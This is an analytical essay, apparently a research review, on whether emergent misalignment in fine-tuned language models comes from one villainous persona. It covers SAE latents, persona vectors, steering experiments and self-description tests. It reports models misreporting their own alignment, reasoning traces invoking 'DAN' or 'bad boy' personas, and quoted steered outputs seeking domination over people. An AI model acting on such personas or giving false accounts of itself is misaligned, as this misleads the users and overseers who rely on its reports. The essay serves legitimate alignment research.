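| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

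OpenAI explains personas to general readers as "types of people", but a scathing review is a type of writing. Wang and colleagues note that many of the ten latents respond to properties that long stretches of a document share, rather than to particular words. Such properties include tone, genre and the narrator's character.

Wang and colleagues group #89, #31 and #55 as "sarcastic persona" latents, partly because in chats all three are most active on instructions to be sarcastic. But such an instruction specifies only a manner of speaking, not what the speaker wants. Some of the top texts for #31 aren't sarcastic, including a news story that mentions a politician adopting a sarcastic tone.

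Latent #89 has an even simpler explanation, since training on bad advice could easily strengthen a representation of bad advice without involving any character. The latent's top texts include a mock yoga lesson with instructions to land squarely on the neck, and mock guidance for executives who want a hostile workplace. The fine-tuning data also consists of bad advice, and Wang and colleagues describe the obviously wrong version as often "cartoonishly wrong".

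### Different latents, different misbehavior

If one character produced the misbehavior, that character's traits should appear together. Wang and colleagues found that different latents control different parts of the misbehavior. Latent #10 made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts without making it less accurate on factual questions, whereas latent #31 caused factual errors. Latent #55 had the strongest effect on how often answers were absurd.

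The fine-tuned models also differ from one another. Those trained on bad advice tend to give users harmful advice, while those trained on insecure code more often mention a desire for control or violations of privacy. Training on obviously wrong advice mostly increased the activation of the sarcasm latents, #31 and #55, while training on subtly wrong advice increased the activation of #249, the understatement latent. Models trained on subtly wrong advice also gave fewer absurd answers and recommended fewer illegal acts. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched the pattern produced by steering with any single latent.

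A supporter of the persona reading could say that each model blends several characters, perhaps mostly a villain but partly a satirist, which the persona selection model allows. But a blend of tones and behaviors would explain the results just as well, and ten adjustable components can fit many patterns. The case for a blend of characters would be stronger if the activity of the latents predicted behavior that nobody had used to interpret them. Wang and colleagues have one result close to this. Models in which latent #55 was more active also gave more absurd answers, although this comparison used only one training run per dataset. They also say they have only a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behavior.

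Latent #10's effect on honesty is also uneven. In a separate test, steering with it made GPT-4o invent more answers about events after its training data ended, but did not make the model more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it lacked. A villain might lie in some situations and not in others, but this supports the persona reading only if its supporters can predict which situations.

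### The "bad boy" in the reasoning

Some misaligned reasoning models mention a persona in the chain of thought they write before answering. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded bad answers. The original model's reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After a version without safety training was rewarded for insecure code, its reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona instead. Other models mentioned "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak character. Models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned such personas on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

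The grader supplied only scores, so the models weren't copying this talk from the training examples. They must already have associated bad answers with characters of this kind. It is less clear whether the talk *causes* the bad answers, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning came before a rewarded answer, even if that reasoning didn't affect the answer. Writing "bad boy" might make insecure code more likely, or it might only describe the coming insecure code, which some other change made more likely.

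Wang and colleagues counted these mentions of a persona but did not test their effect. Researchers could test it by deleting a mention from the model's reasoning, or replacing it with a reference to ChatGPT, and letting the model continue. If this reduced harmful behavior more than an equally long edit elsewhere in the reasoning did, the mentions would be part of the cause. They can't be the whole cause, because misaligned models mention a persona only some of the time.

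The mentions of a persona in o3-mini's reasoning are also weak evidence about what latent #10 represents, because Wang and colleagues found that latent in a different model, GPT-4o. They did not check whether a similar direction in o3-mini becomes more active when its reasoning mentions a bad boy.

### What is in a "persona vector"?

Each of Runjin Chen and colleagues' persona vectors is the difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of answers. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the answers are produced. For a trait such as evil, the researchers write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model then answers 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 answers.

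This procedure produces a vector for whatever the prompts contrast. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. Hallucination here means making up facts, which is a behavior rather than a character. Contrasting instructions to answer in French with instructions to answer in English would also produce a vector, but we would have no reason to think it represented a French person.

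Such a vector may partly measure the instruction itself. Chen and colleagues used their vectors to predict how strongly a trait would appear in an answer. Nadaf points out that, by their own account, the predictions worked mostly by distinguishing types of prompt. He also notes that when they penalized movement along a trait's vector during training, the model learned the trait along other directions. The vector is therefore not the only way a model can represent the trait.

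Even "evil" covers several quite different characters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the texts behind their evil vectors using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm for an ideal, and harm for pleasure, or sadism. Threatened ego and idealism were rare throughout, while sadism became more common early in pre-training. A swindler and a sadist want different things, and averaging over both leaves mainly what they have in common, which is closer to a trait than to either character.

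Steering with a vector doesn't show whether the vector represents a character or a behavior. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested whether vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic and a judge, reduce sycophancy. In a Gemma model, the best role vector reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built specifically for that purpose, and in a Qwen model it did so 98% as much. The role vectors had low cosine similarity to the sycophancy vector. So a vector made from a character and a vector made from a behavior can point in different directions and still have nearly the same effect on that behavior.

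Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that produce these vectors in two small models. In each model, the same three attention heads in one layer contributed most to all six traits they studied, which ranged from evil to humor to chronic helplessness. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off these heads and similar ones in two other layers sharply reduced the traits, while switching off random heads did not. They call the contributing heads "Style Modulation Heads". That evil and humor share these heads suggests the model has a general mechanism for adopting a manner, rather than one specific to villains. But system prompts induced all the traits, so the heads might just pass on the prompt's instructions.

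Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful answers involve more than style. When they steered these heads toward harmful traits, knowledge and instruction following sometimes suffered more than when they steered the residual stream.

### Villain or general badness?

Bad traits tend to rise and fall together. Nadaf reports that Chen's team saw this with the negative traits they studied, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during pre-training. We would expect this if the model represented a character, since villains are often rude, but also if it had a general scale from good to bad.

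*Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues) provides some evidence for a scale. The researchers located personality traits in the activation space, including the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The traits kept much the same arrangement after harmful fine-tuning. Ablating an "Evil" vector raised misalignment above 40%, and amplifying the vector brought it below 3%.

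If the vector switched on a villainous persona, ablating it should have *reduced* the harm. The vector's sign can't explain the increase, because ablation removes the same component whether we use *v* or −*v*. (Amplification does depend on the sign, so the vector presumably points toward the benign end.) Harm may have increased because even misaligned models sit slightly above zero on a scale of goodness. For example, an aligned model might sit at 4 and a misaligned one at 1. Ablation would then move the misaligned model down to 0, and amplification would move it up. The direction would strongly affect the model's behavior even though no villainous persona was active.

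This can't be true of every direction that researchers associate with malice, because ablation did reduce misalignment in other experiments, such as Nadaf's. But it does show that a vector labeled "Evil" can control misalignment without simply turning a villain character on or off.

The stable arrangement of traits also seems to conflict with *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. In that study, researchers gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 different personas to play and measured how many dimensions the resulting activations effectively used. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along perpendicular directions, the measure is:

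(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The number equals 4 if the variation is spread equally over four directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. It was lower in the model trained on insecure code than in the original model or the one trained on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. Both findings could be right, since traits can keep their relative positions while the differences between characters shrink. But if training had only replaced the assistant with a villain, there would be no obvious reason for the model's other characters to become less distinct.

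### Could persona vectors mark out minds?

Beckmann and Butlin put the character interpretation to philosophical use. They ask which entity would have the mind if a language model had anything like one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever has a mind should have fairly coherent beliefs and values.
2. A model behaves too differently across conversations to meet this condition, and even a single conversation can shift from one personality to another.
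3. Personas are coherent, and persona vectors give us a principled way to tell them apart.
4. Personas are therefore serious candidates for being minds.

The mind could be the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, or the machinery that produces this persona in every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have settled which is right, and they still count the whole conversation as a candidate. They also consider the objection that a persona is more like a personality, which an individual can lose or share with others. They call this view "coherent but not compulsory".

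The argument depends mostly on its third step, which rests on three hypotheses about model internals. One is that persona vectors act as gateways to behavior in nearly all contexts. Training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model to invite Hitler to dinner, so the ability must already exist and the vector must give access to it. This is a good argument that the vector controls a wide range of behavior, but the refusal direction does too, and few would call it a character.

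Beckmann and Butlin also propose that personas occupy a space with few dimensions. In Lu and colleagues' data on 275 roles, explaining 70% of the variation took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But differences in style could occupy just as few dimensions. Gemma's second component ran from chefs and bartenders to synthesizers and theorists, which Beckmann and Butlin themselves describe as a contrast between informal and systematic.

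Finally, Beckmann and Butlin propose that this space contains distinct regions that models tend to settle into, including an "evil" one. As evidence, they cite the similar directions that emerge after training on bad medical advice and on extreme-sports advice. But both datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found that the similarity largely disappeared when one of the datasets they compared was code. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that a model that has turned evil during a conversation is hard to return to its earlier behavior. The harmful text already in the conversation could explain this, because models tend to produce text that resembles what came before.

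Their own small experiment is more persuasive, although it concerns the Assistant Axis and not a misalignment direction. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious, left the transcript unchanged, and shifted the stored activations for the model's earlier replies along the axis. They asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the shifted ones. This preliminary result links a direction to the model's self-description with the text held fixed. Nobody seems to have tested latent #10 this way.

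Beckmann and Butlin's philosophical argument relies on the research on emergent misalignment for its claim that the evil persona is coherent. Using its conclusion to support the persona reading of that research would therefore be circular.

### Three tests for a character

A direction that represents a character should respond to who is speaking even when the words are the same. It should distinguish "Take two of these and lie down" said by a doctor from the same sentence said by a poisoner, whereas a direction for crude language would score both the same. Nadaf's directions pass this test, although he defined his speakers only by the advice they give. Latent #10 responds to descriptions of transgressive personas but also to a news report that quotes someone else's slogan, so the evidence for it is indirect and mixed. Researchers could test it by giving GPT-4o the same harmless answer after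 a description of a cruel speaker, after a description of a kind one, and after a warning about cruel content that mentions no speaker. If latent #10 represents a character, its activity on the answer should rise more after the description of the cruel speaker than after the warning.

A direction that represents a character should also produce several traits that fit together. Latent #10 increases illegal recommendations, the removal of safety checks and made-up facts about recent events. The first two fit a criminal character well. But steering often has unintended effects on behavior, so a set of changes is good evidence of a character only if it matches one that researchers described in advance.

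Su and colleagues came closer to this by choosing the character before training. They compared their models trained on an evil character's answers with models trained on answers that were merely incorrect. The incorrect answers caused almost no misalignment and the evil ones caused far more, which suggests that errors alone aren't enough to misalign these models. But the evil answers also contained more malice, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models learned a character or only malicious content.

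The hardest test is whether the direction represents aims and a self-description. The published answers from GPT-4o steered with latent #10 are suggestive. The wish in one answer is for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". In another, the religion exists to make followers comply, and in a third, the change to history is to enslave more people for profit. All three answers share the aim of domination, which a tone of voice alone would not explain.

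But Wang and colleagues selected these three samples, and all three questions invite talk of power. The manner is also inconsistent, mixing the usual assistant style of tidy headings and numbered lists with crude insults. And the samples don't show what the steered model would say about itself. The closest result is from a different model, the version of Gemma 3 that called itself a "harmful assistant" when Vetter and colleagues steered it.

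Researchers could test for a character's aims without relying on what the model says. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that tracks how much a model favors a task. When the model is acting as the ordinary assistant, activity along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an evil persona, the activity becomes high for phishing. If adding latent #10 caused the same reversal before the model had written anything, that would be much better evidence that the latent carries a character's aims. If the model wrote harmful answers while activity along Gilg's direction stayed higher for harmless tasks, latent #10 would look more like a direction for a kind of behavior.

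## Do misaligned models act like one consistent character?

If a single character produces a model's harmful answers, the model's behavior should match how it describes itself and which answers it identifies as its own. For example, a model playing an honest villain would describe itself as a villain and identify cruel advice as typical of itself. A consistency test checks for this match, so it examines self-description, which most steering experiments leave out.

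Fine-tuned models give mixed results on this test. After training on some kinds of bad advice, models describe themselves as misaligned, but equally harmful models trained on other data describe themselves as aligned. Nobody seems to have run the full test on models steered toward misalignment without fine-tuning. Related experiments on risk-taking suggest that steering can change a model's self-description without changing its behavior.

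### Equally harmful models, opposite self-descriptions

Weckauff and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets. To measure behavior, they asked each model 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive subjects, and sampled ten answers to each. A judge model scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and they counted a question as harmful if any of its answers scored above 3.

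They then showed each model descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it more closely resembled in its "values, tendencies, and typical behaviour". One might describe a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes, and the other an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary. The models trained on bad financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of 150 trials. These models gave at least one harmful answer to between 87 and 93% of the questions.

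The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice never identified with the misaligned system, yet they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. The security model had the highest rate of all six models.

The worst of ten answers says little about typical behavior, which is what the models had to describe. If each answer has the same chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is:

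1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A result of 65% requires a *p* of only about 10%, or somewhat more on average if *p* varies between questions. The insecure-code model might therefore give harmless answers nine times out of ten, and if so, it would be right to say it resembles the aligned system. But this doesn't easily explain the split between the models, because the same calculation gives about 30% for the security model and only 18 to 23% for the three models that called themselves misaligned.

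The split is probably less sharp than 0% versus 100%. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the code, security and legal models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Training had moved their self-descriptions part of the way toward misaligned, which a choice between two descriptions couldn't show. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers also asked about each pair of descriptions ten times and counted the majority choice. If so, a model that picked the misaligned system 20% of the time would have a misaligned majority on only about one pair in 150.

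The results of a smaller experiment with Llama 3.1 70B look more like a continuum. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned description and how often it picked its own answer over an alternative.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Picked its own answer when that was harmful | Picked its own answer when that was harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
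| Sports advice | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |

### Do the models recognize their own answers?

The last two columns come from a test in which each model was given one of its own answers and an alternative, and picked the one it would be more likely to write. The original Qwen model wrote each alternative to be the opposite of the real answer, so every pair had one harmful and one harmless answer. In the Qwen experiment, the financial, sports and medical models picked their own harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but picked their own harmless answers no more often than chance. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its harmful ones 14%.

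These results fit the models' self-descriptions, but they hardly measure whether the models recognize their own answers. If a model picks the harmless option with probability *q*, regardless of its source, it will pick its own answer with probability *q* when that answer is harmless and 1 − *q* when it is harmful. The two rates would then add up to 100%. They add up to 111% for the insecure-code version of Qwen, and to 106%, 101% and 113% for the last three Llama models. Nearly all of the result for these models therefore reflects which kind of answer they treat as typical of themselves. The sums for the other Llama models are higher, but those models gave only six to eight harmless answers to test. Pairing each harmful answer with an equally harmful one from another model would test recognition better.

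Poor judgment of harm doesn't explain the split either. When Weckauff and colleagues asked the models to predict the judge's scores, all six overestimated the harm in their harmless answers and underestimated it in their harmful ones. Showing them the answer helped only a little, and they made the same errors about other models' answers.

### When conduct and self-description agree

The financial, sports and medical models offer some support for the persona reading. Each was trained on bad advice in one field, yet they identified with systems that endorse stereotypes and dismiss discrimination. A character with generally bad values would explain why both their answers and self-descriptions changed so broadly.

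A general preference for harmful text would also explain this result, because the description of the misaligned system is itself offensive. Researchers could check this by asking the same models which description fits the *original* Qwen model. A model that had taken on a malicious character should choose differently for itself and for the original, whereas a model that only prefers the more harmful option would choose it both times.

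An earlier study, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), also found that models' descriptions of themselves tended to match their behavior. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across the 15 original, misaligned and retrained models, harmfulness and self-rated misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.79.

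That correlation mostly shows that both measures rise after harmful training and fall after corrective training, though the amounts can be quite different. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmfulness of answers | Harmful options chosen in hypothetical cases | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
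| Then retrained on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After being retrained on correct trivia, the models described themselves as almost harmless, although the two smaller ones still gave many harmful answers. If one character had produced both the answers and the self-descriptions, we would expect both to recover together. As in the Qwen experiment, training on insecure code changed the models' self-descriptions only moderately.

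Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's self-description can also get worse without its behavior getting worse. They trained models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but gave harmful answers about equally often.

### Could the character be lying?

A supporter of the persona reading could reply that a deceitful villain would call itself aligned and disown its harmful answers, and so would a self-deceived villain that sincerely believed its advice was good. The persona selection model doesn't predict how honest the resulting character will be.

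Either character could explain the legal and security models. But if we attribute an open villain persona to every model that admits to being misaligned, and a deceitful or self-deceived persona to every model that doesn't, the persona explanation is compatible with any pattern of self-reports and can't predict which one we will see.

Weckauff and colleagues don't know what property of the data causes the split, but it might depend on how researchers wrote the data rather than on its subject. All three datasets that led models to call themselves misaligned came from Turner's group. The legal and security datasets came from James Chua and colleagues, who, as Vetter and colleagues note, removed overtly harmful answers so that only subtle harm remained.

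This is easy to test because Chua's group also released a medical dataset. Researchers could train the same Qwen model on that dataset and compare it with the model trained on Turner's medical data. If only the model trained on the subtler data called itself aligned, a supporter of the persona reading could argue that subtle harm suggests a deceitful author, and use that idea to predict how models trained on new datasets would describe themselves.

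The existing results fit rather poorly with the idea that misaligned models act like a careful liar. A character trying to pass as aligned should rate itself about as well as the original model does, but the code, security and legal models rated themselves as somewhat misaligned on the graded scale. To learn how a deceptive character scores, researchers could instruct the original model to play an open villain and, separately, a villain who hides its motives, and give both the same tests.

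Ordinary models also fail tests of this kind, which makes the mismatch less surprising. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 chat models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior on tasks adapted from psychology. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in humans, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion.

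*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that the questionnaires partly cause the mismatch between broad traits and specific tasks, and notes that they predict behavior only to a limited extent. But *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports poorly predicted the behavior of 25 models even in scenarios written to match the questionnaire statements.

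So we can't interpret a model's wrong description of itself as we would a person's. The mismatch between how the model describes itself and how it acts is weak evidence that harmful training made it less like a character than an ordinary assistant is. It may instead mean that ordinary assistants aren't integrated characters either, which would also be a problem for the persona reading.

### Separate directions for harm and self-description

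To look for an explanation, Weckauff and colleagues compared each model's harm direction with a self-assessment direction, the difference in activations between answers in which the model rated itself misaligned and answers in which it rated itself aligned. The two directions had a cosine similarity close to zero in every model. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model represents harmful behavior and self-assessment separately, so training can change one without the other.

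This preliminary result doesn't explain the split, because the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the financial, sports and medical models, whose conduct and self-descriptions agreed. Training can move a model along two directions even when they are perpendicular.

The method would also tend to produce a low similarity between the two directions. The harm direction comes from answers to open questions, while the self-assessment direction comes mostly from short ratings and choices. The researchers averaged activations over the tokens of each answer, so the self-assessment direction may largely encode the words or numbers the model used to rate itself. Steering along each direction and measuring both behavior and self-description would be more informative than comparing the directions.

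### Does harmful training weaken every character?

The consistency test assumes that a model can keep a character steady from one answer to the next. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training weakens this ability. They had models from four families role-play 100 different people and answer 30 moral questions as each one. The models gave ratings from 0 to 5 and repeated every answer ten times. Ratings shifted toward the extremes in GPT-4o and in the other three families.

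To measure repeatability, they calculated the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each combination of role and question, and averaged these into σ̄. They call the inverse "robustness":

*R* = 1/σ̄

Training on insecure code made repeated answers about four times as variable (σ̄), which is an average fall in robustness of 75%. Training on secure code also made them about two and a half times as variable, a 60% fall, so harmless fine-tuning caused much of the instability.

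When repeated ratings varied, they varied more widely after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Of the ratings that varied, 49 to 74% did so by two points or more after insecure code, compared with 29 to 33% after secure code. In the insecure-code version of GPT-4o, repeated ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations, so the same character sometimes nearly reversed its moral opinion. Gaps that large occurred for two combinations after secure code and none in the original model.

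Bad advice had a similar but smaller effect. In two Qwen models, robustness fell by 38 to 47% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and by 26% after training on good medical advice. The changes don't seem to come from a general loss of ability, since training on insecure code caused no detectable drop on a broad knowledge test. GPT-4o also answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple lookup task that used the same response format.

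The evidence from activations is weaker. Costa and Vicente found that Qwen3-235B's personas varied along fewer dimensions after training on insecure code. At the last layer, the number of dimensions was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point, and each result comes from a single training run. Moving every persona equally far in the same "dark" direction wouldn't change the number of dimensions, so such a shift alone can't explain the drop at the last layer.

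Costa and Vicente also compared misaligned models with the original models playing eight openly toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a vengeful prison guard. In these roles, the original models gave little weight to care or fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both highly, and most also rated values such as loyalty, authority and purity higher. None of the eight characters matched this profile.

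This is evidence against an openly toxic character, but a deceitful one would also claim to care about others. A model that had simply become more likely to give high ratings would produce much the same profile. Adding statements such as "Other people's suffering doesn't matter" would help detect such a model, because it would tend to agree with these too.

A model can become worse at keeping characters apart and also shift toward a darker one, as Costa and Vicente point out. A model that had shifted toward a villainous character might then fail the consistency test because it couldn't keep up any character for long. But this is an unlikely explanation for the code, security and legal versions of Qwen, which chose the aligned description very consistently.

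To separate the two changes, Costa and Vicente propose pairing harmful training with a second objective that keeps the model's role-play answers close to the original model's. If the model still became broadly harmful, misalignment wouldn't require damage to its other characters.

### What happens in models that are only steered?

All of these misaligned models had been fine-tuned, which can change behavior and self-description separately. Steering along one direction is a cleaner test. If the direction represents an integrated character, adding it to a well-behaved model should change both how the model behaves and how it describes itself. A Gemma 3 model called itself a "harmful assistant" when steered, which is encouraging, but this example comes from reading answers rather than from a systematic comparison.

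The closest systematic study is about risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models as the models answered questionnaires about themselves and, separately, as they played two games of chance. In one game, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some of them carry a penalty. The researchers computed steering directions from several sources and compared their effects with those of random directions.

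- Directions from descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality had a clear effect in 31 of 40 tests of self-description and in none of the 40 tests of behavior. One of these methods followed the recipe for persona vectors.
- Directions from the model's own choices in a game had a clear effect in all 16 tests of behavior, but their typical effect on self-description was no larger than that of random directions.
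- Directions from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" often affected both. But only 32% of their effect on behavior remained after the researchers removed components related to surface cues, mainly words about choosing larger quantities.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a behavior direction *B* with a self-description direction *S*:

*v* = (1 − β)*B* + *s*β*S*

The weight β sets how much *S* contributes, *s* is either +1 or −1, and the result is rescaled before it is added. Behavior and self-description moved together in 91% of cases when *s* was +1. When *s* was −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

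This is a strong reason not to treat a vector made from descriptions of a character as the source of that character's conduct, but it may apply less well to emergent misalignment. The behavior directions kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they hardly represent a general taste for risk. Misalignment directions affect a much wider range of answers. Many of the standard questions are also about what the model wishes or thinks, so conduct and self-description overlap more than in a card game.

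A direction learned from choices can change how a model describes itself. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a steering vector only on risky choices, and it also made the model describe itself as a risk-taker. Kocielnik and colleagues derived their choice vectors differently, by contrasting card-game situations in which the model took more or less risk. Those vectors may have captured features of the situations rather than anything about the model.

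Even when a model's self-description changes, the change can be narrow. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, took a vector from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to the original model. When asked questions such as whether it writes secure or insecure code, the steered model correctly described the learned habit in 76% of its answers, compared with 85% for the fine-tuned model. A vector for risky economic choices worked similarly, but the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, and neither made the model much more likely to describe the other habit.

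If both vectors represented the same reckless character, we would expect each to bring out both admissions. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may instead adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts. They scored what the steered models said about their code but not the code itself, so a vector that mainly made the word "insecure" more likely could have scored well.

Researchers could run the missing test using the medical, legal and security versions of Qwen, which have similar harm directions but describe themselves differently. They could add each direction to the original Qwen model, at strengths that cause equal harm, and ask the model which of the two AI systems it resembles. If the shared part of these directions represents an openly malicious character, all three should make the model choose the misaligned system. If the model gives harmful answers under all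 three but still chooses the aligned system, the medical model's self-description must depend on something else that its training changed.
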